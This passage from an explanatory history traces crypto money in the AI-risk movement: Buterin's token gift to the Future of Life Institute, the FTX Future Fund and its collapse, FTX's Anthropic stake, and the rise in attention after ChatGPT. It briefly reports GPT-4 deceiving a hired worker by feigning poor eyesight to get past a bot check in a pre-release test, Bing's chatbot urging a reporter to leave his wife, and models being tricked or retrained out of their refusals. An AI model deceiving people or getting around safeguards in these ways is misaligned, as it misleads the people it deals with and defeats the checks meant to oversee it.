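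Buterin thought that FLI would get $10 million to $25 million for its half, which had a quoted value of hundreds of millions. A quoted price is only the price of the latest trade. Suppose someone owns 100 tokens and the last one sold for $10, so the holding is worth $1,000 on paper. If buyers want ten tokens at $10, ten more at $6 and another ten at $3, and nobody wants the rest, the owner can raise only $190. The market for Shiba Inu was like this in May 2021. The price fell 33% after Buterin gave about 50 trillion tokens to the Indian fund, before the fund had worked out how to sell them. The head of the exchange Crypto.com told McGregor and colleagues that there weren't enough buyers to absorb so many.

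FLI recorded Buterin's gift at $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises FLI's tax returns, shows total donations of $670.5 million for 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. If the whole loss came from selling Buterin's tokens, they brought in about $542 million, or 81% of their book value. Buterin estimates that FLI got roughly $500 million, 20 to 50 times what he had expected. He said CryptoRelief managed a similar sale.

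FLI had been a small organisation, receiving $481,825 in 2020 and $13.5 million in total up to then, including whatever part of Elon Musk's $10 million had reached it. Its returns for those years list no salaries. Even the $10 million at the bottom of Buterin's range would have equalled more than four years of FLI's average income since 2015, and the actual gift was 49 times the total it had ever received.

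### Where FLI's money went

FLI spent $16.1 million in 2021 and had $537.1 million at the end of that year. At the end of 2022 it had $11.6 million. The table combines figures from its tax returns and the accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register.

| Year | Donations to FLI | Of which from the Lightcone Foundation | Total spending | Left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | none | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
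| 2021 | $670.5 million | none | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | none | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $4.25 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $21.05 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 show grants of $372.7 million and a loss of $150.8 million on investments. The loss equaled 28% of the institute's assets at the start of the year. The US stock market fell by about a fifth that year.

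Most of the grant money that can be traced went to two organisations that FLI had just set up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of its grants, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation (not the group that runs LessWrong) and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but Siviq, another database of tax filings, shows the matching receipt in Lightcone's return for 2022, and Cause IQ shows the Future of Life Foundation's receipt in the same year. Other grants that seem to date from 2022 total about $4 million, which leaves about $181 million with no recipient in these databases. That money may have gone abroad, because US charities do not have to name foreign recipients on their returns.

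Lightcone's first board consisted of four of FLI's directors: Max Tegmark, his wife Mihaela Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Tallinn. FLI probably had a legal reason for this arrangement. The IRS may classify a US charity that depends on one person's gift as a private foundation, and private foundations can do almost no lobbying. FLI now avoids that status by being a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to support another one, in this case the Future of Life Foundation.

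Lightcone has been sending the money back since 2023. It gave FLI $4.25 million and then $21.05 million in investments. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 both list these amounts. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million, 99% of FLI's income. Adding up the returns of all these organisations therefore counts the same dollars two or three times. Kindora puts FLI's "annual giving" at $207.1 million, but 94% of that was transferred to its two sister organisations.

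Other donors have given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) very little. Excluding Lightcone's grants, it received $624,714 in donations in 2023, $86,620 in 2024 and $36,821 in 2025. The 2025 donations from outside its own group would have paid for less than seven hours of its work. On the *Finances* page of its website, FLI says it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base".

Some of the money went to causes only loosely connected with AI. FLI and Lightcone together gave $16.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded and which compares how different outlets report the same events. FLI also paid for research on the effects of nuclear war and for a project to conserve biodiversity. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* lists FLI's grants for 2024, including $1.5 million for an international association for safe AI and $750,000 for the Federation of American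 Scientists to study AI and global risk.

### Buterin's objection and FLI's reply

On March 13, 2026, Buterin published a long post on X to explain where he disagreed with FLI, because, he wrote, people kept linking him to its policies over his gift. He wrote that in 2021 FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major existential risks, along with work to promote peace and improve public knowledge, but that it had later made "cultural and political action" its primary method.

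Malwa reports that Buterin objects to FLI's main approach to engineered diseases, which is to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. Buterin calls this very fragile, because people can trick a model into answering or retrain it to drop its refusals. He fears that each failure will lead to a harsher remedy, first a ban on AI models that anyone can download and modify, then support for one trusted company that prevents all others from catching up. He adds that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, though those agencies are sometimes the source of the danger. He praises some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on "pro-human" AI that drew support from the left and the right and from several continents.

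FLI's accounts support Buterin on the direction of the change. It spent $961,000 on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, $5.8 million. Their share of all spending doubled in two years to 13%. Grants still made up 58% of spending in 2025, and the accounts do not separate grants for campaigning from grants for research. The accounts also don't show whether campaigning was a mistake. Buterin reported FLI's defence that AI is advancing fast and somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. A person who expects superhuman AI within a few years could reasonably think that the 2021 plan was out of date.

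FLI did not immediately answer questions from CoinDesk, the news site that first ran Malwa's article. The closest thing to a formal reply is FLI's finances page, which calls the gift "unconditional", describes it as protection for FLI's independence, and states that Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". Buterin does not dispute this. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he wrote that funding an institution does not by itself entitle anyone to a part in its decisions.

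Both sides agree that Buterin, the largest donor in FLI's history, has no control over it. Thiel had some influence over the Singularity Institute because it needed his next donation, but Buterin gave FLI enough in one transfer to last many years, so he had nothing left to withhold. He raised his concerns with FLI privately several times, apparently without much effect, before he made them public.

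Buterin could have limited the gift to research or handed over the tokens in stages. But the price could have collapsed while lawyers drafted an agreement, so he hurried, and he thought he was giving away $25 million at most. A general plan is a reasonable basis for a gift of that size, so if he made a mistake, it was in underestimating the amount.

Tallinn has given FLI far less than Buterin, but he co-founded it and sits on its five-member board. An earlier version of the finances page listed him as the only exception to its statement that donors do not influence FLI's positions. The current version describes him as taking part in decisions on the same terms as every other director. Either way, his influence comes from his board seat, which he would keep if he stopped donating.

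Supporters of unrestricted gifts can fairly answer that Buterin's gift left FLI independent of everyone else as well as of him. FLI takes no money from AI companies or governments, so it can offend both without risking its funding. But this also means that no outside funder can make it change course, and after 2021 its board was accountable mostly to itself.

### Beside the Facebook fortune

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and soon began to work with Holden Karnofsky's GiveWell. Their joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, started making grants on AI risk in 2015 and became a separate organisation in 2017. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in these grants from 2015 to 2023, an average of about $37 million a year, though the amounts varied a great deal and grew quickly after ChatGPT's release.

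Until 2020, cryptocurrency holders gave far less than Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI alone, at least 18 times the total that the anonymous Ethereum investor who gave to MIRI that year has ever given it. FLI received $2.7 million from all its donors combined in 2018, $2.4 million in 2019 and less than half a million in 2020. Another anonymous investor, who gave to MIRI in 2018, has given at least $15.9 million in total, but even if that whole amount had come in 2018, it would have been less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave in an average year.

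In 2021 crypto donors overtook Open Philanthropy, at least on paper. Buterin's tokens brought FLI more in a few months than Open Philanthropy gave the field in nine years, but FLI invested much of that money. Excluding transfers to its sister organisations and the untraced $181 million, FLI spent at most about $100 million from 2021 to 2025, or $20 million a year on average, and almost half of it in 2025. If the $181 million paid for work on AI in 2022, crypto supplied more money than Open Philanthropy that year, even before counting FTX's grants.

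For 2023 the two sources look closer in size. Tallinn's $44 million was more than Open Philanthropy's yearly average, and FLI spent another $10 million outside its own group. But Tallinn also funds work on other existential risks, not all of his money comes from crypto, and Open Philanthropy was probably giving well above its average by then. Crypto was most likely the field's second-largest source of money, after the Facebook fortune, in every year except 2021 and perhaps 2022.

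The answer varies much more between individual organisations. At MIRI, crypto holders gave at least one and a half times as much as Open Philanthropy. At FLI they gave far more than Open Philanthropy, whose total support the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts at $1.9 million. Without Buterin, FLI would probably have remained the group of academics it was in 2020, with half a million dollars a year and no salaries to pay. It could still have written open letters, which cost little, but it could not have employed staff with a payroll of $5 million or given away $26.7 million in a year.

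Cryptocurrency money therefore mattered most in the areas where Open Philanthropy gave least. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of the movement's long effort to persuade elite institutions. A cryptocurrency created as a joke had made FLI rich, so it could campaign in public without Open Philanthropy's approval. The two funders also cooperated. In 2022, FLI appears to have granted $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, to help pay for its fellowships for young AI researchers.

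## FTX and crypto money in AI companies, 2021 to 2025

Unlike Buterin and McCaleb, who made their fortunes in crypto and then gave some of the money away, Sam Bankman-Fried decided to give before he had any money and chose his career accordingly. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) reports that he attributed his moves into finance and then crypto to "earning to give", the effective altruist idea that some people can do more good by earning a lot and donating it than by working for a charity.

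Bankman-Fried worked at the trading firm Jane Street before he founded Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, with other effective altruists in 2017. Bitcoin then cost more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States, so a trader could profit by buying it in America and selling it in Asia. A former employee disputed the common story that this trade made Bankman-Fried rich, in a comment under the resignation letter of Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran his charitable fund. The former employee wrote that Alameda could not get around South Korea's controls on moving money. It made perhaps $10 million to $30 million in Japan, by this account, but lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement before much of its staff quit in 2018. Bankman-Fried's fortune came later, mostly from FTX, the crypto exchange he started in 2019, which investors eventually valued at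 $32 billion.

Some who quit thought he was dishonest and reckless with money. The same former employee had heard that colleagues warned leading effective altruists at the time. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and learned only that the split had been hard. These people wrote within days of FTX's collapse, when it was easy to remember having had doubts, so their comments are weak evidence of what anyone knew in 2018.

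### How the Future Fund gave money away

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund* describes the launch as a major influx of money into AI safety and longtermist causes. Nick Beckstead, who had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a few colleagues.

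The fund's main experiment was regranting. It gave outsiders a budget, let them choose projects, and paid them according to how much they granted and how well. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund’s Regranting Program* (2022) puts a typical budget between $250,000 and a few million dollars. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest but otherwise deferred a good deal to the regrantor, and they usually decided within 72 hours. One regrantor found a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on the subject. The fund approved the grant within a day, before he had to answer a law firm's job offer.

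The regrantors' names were private. Commenters on the fund's progress report mostly defended this, arguing that applicants would otherwise pester and flatter the regrantors. One conceded that secrecy also made it easier to favour friends.

The fund also ran an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and its staff made grants themselves. FTX Future Fund (2022) gave these figures in June 2022:

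| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | For AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million | 7% |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | $5 million | 19% |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million | 15% |

The AI column adds up to $21 million because of rounding. AI received less than biological risks ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). Most of the AI grants came from regrantors. The staff's largest investments included $10 million for a company developing a Covid vaccine.

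Some of the money for effective altruism also helped the AI risk movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, received about $14 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received $2 million. Counting all $34 million of the effective altruism money as AI funding raises the AI share to 41%. That is surely too high, because the conferences and student groups also serve effective altruism's other causes.

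By September the fund had reported about $160 million in grants and investments. Its grants database suggests that about a fifth of this, $32 million, was for AI safety. The largest named AI grant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought hoped that people could supervise an AI system more reliably by checking each step of its work than by judging only the final answer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, got $1.5 million for research on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students. Many grants were much smaller, such as $3,000 to $20,000 for a student's summer of research.

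### The collapse and its grantees

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of the firm's apparent wealth was a token that FTX had invented. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. Alameda had been using their deposits, so FTX could not pay them all, and FTX stopped withdrawals on November 8.

The Future Fund's team resigned two days later, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind it. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

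Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid got nothing, even if they had already left a job or hired someone. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that researchers at top universities had lost promised funds, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

The second group had reason to worry, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain payments, including gifts, through what is called a clawback. The estate can go back two years before the bankruptcy, and often further under state law. It has to show either that the payer meant to cheat its creditors, or that the payer was insolvent and got too little in return. FTX filed in November 2022, so the two-year period covered every grant the Future Fund made. Many grantees had heard of a 90-day limit, but that rule mainly concerns payments of existing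 debts.

Good faith does not protect a charity that gave nothing of value in exchange for a donation. If a charity received $1 million from FTX in June 2022 and honestly spent $700,000 of it on salaries, the FTX estate may still claim the full $1 million, and the charity would have to find $700,000 elsewhere. If it had sold FTX a building for a fair price of $1 million, it could keep the money. In 1998, Congress protected many ordinary donations by individuals, but the exemption doesn't cover gifts from companies.

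The estate had little reason to try to recover small grants, because it would have had to pay lawyers to do so. By June 2022 the fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000, totaling about $2 million, while its 41 largest grants totaled $109 million.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the movement's largest settlement. In late 2023, its British and American branches agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a $1.25 million grant from FTX, reasoning that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required. Longterm Wiki preserves the center's disclosure of its FTX funding. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that the estate was also looking into $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety.

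The dispute with Lightcone Infrastructure concerned Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone turned into a conference venue. In 2024 the estate demanded almost $5 million, alleging that FTX money had helped buy the property. A Lightcone representative, evidently its head, Oliver Habryka, had given a different account under the resignation letter in November 2022. He wrote that he had distrusted Bankman-Fried and had urged Lightcone to borrow from someone else for a property purchase, because a long loan would have tied it too closely to FTX. But Lightcone accepted FTX grants, partly because he thought they would come with more freedom, and partly to leave other funders' money for better uses.

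Both accounts could be largely true. A lender can finance most of a purchase while grants cover a deposit, repairs or the salaries of the people who run the building. The estate also didn't need to trace its money to the hotel, since it could seek to recover a gift that Lightcone had spent on something else. Open Philanthropy was another large donor to Lightcone. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists grants of $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023.

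### The stake in Anthropic

FTX put far more money into one AI company, Anthropic, than into all the movement's nonprofits. *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic accounted for $500 million of that, or about 94%, and the other organisations for some $30 million.

Bankman-Fried led the $580 million funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022, when the company was about a year old. FTX's $500 million reportedly bought 13.6% of Anthropic, and later investment diluted this to 7.8% by early 2024. The shares carried no votes and Bankman-Fried got no board seat, so the investment gave him no formal say in how Anthropic developed or released its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to keep him at a distance.

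FTX gave Anthropic money when the company badly needed it. Cryptonewz's *Google Invests in AI Company Anthropic Despite Ties to FTX Co-Founder* reports that Anthropic had raised a little over $700 million before Google invested, so about 70% of its early capital came from FTX. Yet Google paid around $300 million for 10% of Anthropic in late 2022, at a price roughly similar to FTX's. Anthropic could probably have found another large investor within a year, but until then it would have had to train its first models with much less computing power.

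The FTX bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares in March 2024 for $884 million. The largest buyer was a firm owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. The estate sold the rest that June for $452 million. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Anthropic's value then rose roughly tenfold by September 2025.

The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, mostly its former customers. Under the 2024 repayment plan, most were due more than they had lost at November 2022 prices, although many complained that their coins had since become much more valuable. The Anthropic shares supplied less than a tenth of the money for the plan. None of the profit reached the AI risk movement, which also had to repay some of the grants.

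### What surveys found about the movement's reputation

Commentators began predicting damage to the movement before anyone had measured a change in opinion. Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn wrote that AI safety research "may well suffer" if effective altruism fell into disrepute, because donors would give less and talented students might stay away. He added that many AI ethics researchers would be content with that.

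Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, surveyed effective altruists that winter. Their satisfaction with the community was between half a point and one point lower on a ten-point scale than before the collapse. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in the community's leaders or public figures, though most still trusted its organisations. The survey probably understates the damage, since the people most disgusted may have left the community without answering. Rethink Priorities was also not a neutral observer, because the Future Fund had awarded it $700,000.

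Before FTX collapsed, a Rethink Priorities survey found that between 2.6% and 6.7% of US adults had heard of effective altruism, depending on how strictly the researchers tested their knowledge. With awareness so low, a scandal could give people a bad first impression of the movement, but could hardly cause a sharp fall in its general popularity. Journalists, officials and students at elite universities were more likely to have heard of it, and national polls are a poor guide to their opinions.

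These surveys also concern effective altruism, and someone who came to despise Bankman-Fried could still worry about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX went bankrupt, so ChatGPT could also explain much of any later change in attitudes to AI risk.

### From mining to AI computing

Crypto also contributed to the AI industry through companies that had no interest in the movement. Miners run computers that compete to add payments to a cryptocurrency's shared record, and they earn new coins when they succeed. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do almost nothing else. Until September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using miners, people mined ether with graphics processors, which AI companies also use to train models.

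CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, an ether-mining business founded by commodity traders. It started renting out processors in 2019, so it had another business when ether mining ended. Its early machines were of limited use for large language models because miners favoured cheap video-game cards, which lacked the memory and fast connections that training requires. CoreWeave bought newer processors from Nvidia, which also invested in it in 2023. That August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips. Magnetar Capital, a hedge fund that had backed it since 2021, helped lead the loan.

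Other miners' power connections proved more useful to AI companies than their machines. A data centre may have to wait years for a large supply of electricity, and some bitcoin miners already had one. In 2024, Core Scientific, a miner that had just come out of bankruptcy, agreed to provide CoreWeave with about 200 megawatts for 12 years. The sites could keep their power supply, but the bitcoin machines had to be removed and the buildings needed new cooling and wiring.

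Crusoe, founded in 2018, began by placing containers of bitcoin-mining machines beside oil wells and running them on gas that the drillers would otherwise have burned off. The mining chips were useless for AI, and scattered wells could not power a huge data centre. Crusoe sold its mining operation to NYDIG, a bitcoin company, in March 2025. By then it was building a data centre for OpenAI's use in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of more than a gigawatt. Crusoe still had its experience of building quickly wherever power was cheap, and it kept some of its backers. Valor Equity Partners led a funding round in 2021, when Crusoe was mainly a miner, and co-led another in 2025. Thiel's Founders Fund led the round in between.

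Crypto gave both companies a start, but lenders, Nvidia and the customers of AI companies paid for most of their later growth. CoreWeave's August 2023 loan alone was about 70 times the Future Fund's spending on AI safety. It is less clear that the former miners sped up AI progress overall. Nvidia could not make enough advanced chips in 2023, so another cloud company would have bought CoreWeave's share if CoreWeave hadn't. The miners' electricity probably mattered more from 2024, when power became harder to find.

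### Whether the money and its loss mattered

*Field building* credits the movement's breakthrough partly to the Future Fund. Judging only by the amount of money, this is plausible, because in roughly six months the fund reported nearly as much funding for AI safety as Open Philanthropy had been giving in an average year.

Two of its grants are fairly directly connected to the public debate of 2023. The fund offered AI Impacts, a small research group, up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers. In the group's 2022 survey, nearly half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and journalists often quoted that result the following year. The fund also gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel $76,000 to hire an editor and a research assistant and to travel to his guests. He later became one of the best-known interviewers of AI executives and researchers.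 The Center for AI Safety, which received FTX's $6.5 million, organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023.

But other donors might well have paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million to the same organisation in November 2022, the month of the collapse. The grant may not have replaced FTX's money, but it shows that another large donor wanted to support the organisation. The FTX Future Fund expected that the best of its staff's own grants "would largely get funded anyway", and those grants made up more than half of its spending in June. It had a stronger claim to have made a difference through regranting, since most regrants went to projects that the staff would not otherwise have noticed.

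The fund's timing also counts against the strong claim. It operated for less than nine months, and many of its grants paid for salaries or study over the next one to three years. It may have helped some people be ready when ChatGPT drew attention to the subject, but it did not build the institutions that journalists and officials turned to first, most of which had existed for years.

Losing FTX did set back particular people and projects. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimates that the collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year of expected funding across all of the Future Fund's causes. In September 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was short by $450,000 a month and the Infrastructure Fund by $550,000. Both are smaller funds that support individuals and new projects. Part of their shortfall came from a change in their relationship with Open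 Philanthropy rather than from the loss of FTX.

Overall funding for AI safety shrank only briefly, if at all. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts it at $111.2 million in 2024, including $10 million from a US National Science Foundation programme and $9.9 million from grants that OpenAI had announced. These two sources, which had given nothing comparable in 2022, together replaced more than half of the Future Fund's $32 million.

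The field would still have had more money if FTX had been honest and solvent. If the lost funding was $300 million a year, and 15% to 20% of it had gone to AI, the movement would have had another $45 million to $60 million in 2024, about 50% more. This assumes that Bankman-Fried's wealth would have lasted, which is doubtful because his fortune was made up of his own company's tokens and shares. People had planned careers and organisations around money that may never have existed.

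The collapse also made the movement's funding less varied. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million. No other private grantmaker in the field gave nearly as much as either. An applicant whom both rejected could no longer try one of a hundred regrantors.

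## ChatGPT and the dispute over attention, 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January 2023, two months after its release. Few of them had probably read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on March 14, and by the end of May the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning about human extinction from AI.

### Why working systems persuaded people

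Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued for years that people would eventually build machines more capable than themselves, and that such machines would be hard to control. Before 2022, a sceptic could accept both claims and still do nothing, because the machines seemed many decades away. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023, mainly to criticise the industry freely. He told The New York Times that he had expected superhuman AI to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio cut his estimate from decades or centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades.

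AI Impacts, the research group whose survey FTX's fund had offered to support, measured the change among AI researchers in general. In its summer 2022 survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers gave even odds of this by 2047, but the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 5% in both surveys.

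Chatbots also let people see the problem of control directly. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release, the model claimed to have poor eyesight and got a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Neither incident hurt anyone, and a chatbot's declaration of love is poor evidence that machines will want to take over. But anyone could now see that a company might sell an AI system without knowing how it would behave, and people needed no training in philosophy or programming to find this worrying.

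### The pause letter and the extinction statement

FLI published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation. Early signers included Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI director, also signed. Some early signatures were fake, including one for Meta's Yann LeCun, who disagreed with the letter. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

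The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, and no major laboratory paused. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on May 30. Its single sentence, quoted in full in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy. This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, along with Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and two of the movement's main funders, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk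 and Meta's leaders did not sign.

The executives signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but not the other text, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. The statement mattered more for the movement's standing. Critics had often dismissed fear of extinction as science fiction, and this became harder after two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning publicly endorsed the statement.

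Both organisers of the 2023 letters had crypto money. FLI was funded by the proceeds of Vitalik Buterin's tokens, and the Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX. This money paid for staff who could write a text, collect signatures and brief reporters, but it wasn't needed to attract famous signatories. Musk, Hassabis and Stephen Hawking all signed an open letter on AI research that FLI published in January 2015, a few days before Musk announced his $10 million gift. The 2023 letters came out soon after the public had first tried the product they warned about.

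### How far attention and the field grew

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, compares the number of AI stories on the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number rose tenfold from a level that was already historically high, and AI became more closely associated with danger. The count ends in spring 2023 and covers all AI news, so it cannot separate interest in extinction from interest in homework and jobs.

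The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so hardly changed between 2021 and December 2022, then jumped by 14 percentage points in eight months and stayed there. YouGov, which asked directly about extinction, found slightly less concern in mid-2025 than in April 2023, despite two more years of campaigning and much better AI systems.

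The longest data series on research comes from *Whose Safety?*, which used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences from their abstracts. It defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and counts general reliability separately. Stephen McAleese, who also wrote a widely used overview of the field's funding, has estimated how many people work full-time on AI safety.

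| Measure | Earlier figure | 2023 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% | 50% (June 2025) |
| Americans concerned that AI could end the human race | none | 46% | 43% (mid-2025) |
| Safety papers at ten conferences | 34 (2020) | 160 | 1,282 (2025) |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% (2020) | 1.5% | 6.4% (2025) |
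| People working full-time on AI safety | about 400 (2022) | none | about 1,100 (2025) |

The number of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while the full-time workforce grew less than threefold in three years. Most of the new papers therefore probably came from people outside the movement. Using a broader definition of safety, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, about 8,400 of whom had just one paper in the collection. Many were presumably students and academics who had turned to language models along with the rest of computer science.

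According to *Whose Safety?*, 72% of the safety papers concern how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 papers out of 2,182 deal with controlling an uncooperative AI, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. Safety research has grown, but mostly in the study of language models and much less in the study of extinction.

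Spending is harder to track because the yearly estimates do not all include the same funders. The field spent an estimated $111.2 million in 2024. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in technical research grants, to be awarded over five months. That was nearly as much as the $46 million it had given for all AI safety work in 2023.

### What the order of events implies about money

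The timing rules out new money as the main cause of the steep rise in public attention over the nine months after November 2022. Grants from FTX, one of the field's largest funders, stopped that month, which should have slowed the rise if new gifts had been driving it. Other donors kept giving, but none increased their grants quickly enough to explain a tenfold rise in news coverage by May 2023.

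Older funding may also have contributed. About 400 people were already working on AI safety in 2022, many of them paid by Open Philanthropy or crypto donors, and reporters could quote them. Without them, ChatGPT would still have frightened the public, but perhaps mainly about cheating, fraud and unemployment.

Attention also brought in some of the money, since several funders gave more only after ChatGPT appeared. The movement's 2024 budget therefore cannot explain the headlines of 2023.

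### The TESCREAL argument

Some of the sharpest critics of the new attention had warned about language models before ChatGPT existed. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the subject (she says Google fired her) and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. In 2024 she and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes transhumanism, the hope of re-engineering humans into a superior species, as the backbone of the bundle, and extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it.

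According to its abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the paper first argues that nobody can properly test artificial general intelligence (AGI) for safety. A system built for one purpose, such as reading X-rays, can be tested for that purpose, but AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so it has no specification to test against.

Gebru and Torres then ask why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, they trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. A summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that the paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second hopes to improve people through genetic engineering and other technology. Gebru and Torres conclude that the old prejudices survive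 among the builders of AGI, and that these builders use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harming people with little power. They want researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead of AGI.

The engineering argument does not depend on the history. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle, also thinks that nobody knows how to make a general AI safe. He thinks companies should stop trying to build one, which puts him closer to Gebru than to Altman on that question.

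In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the grouping. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine how it goes. An outsider who didn't know about these shared assumptions would find their disagreement baffling.

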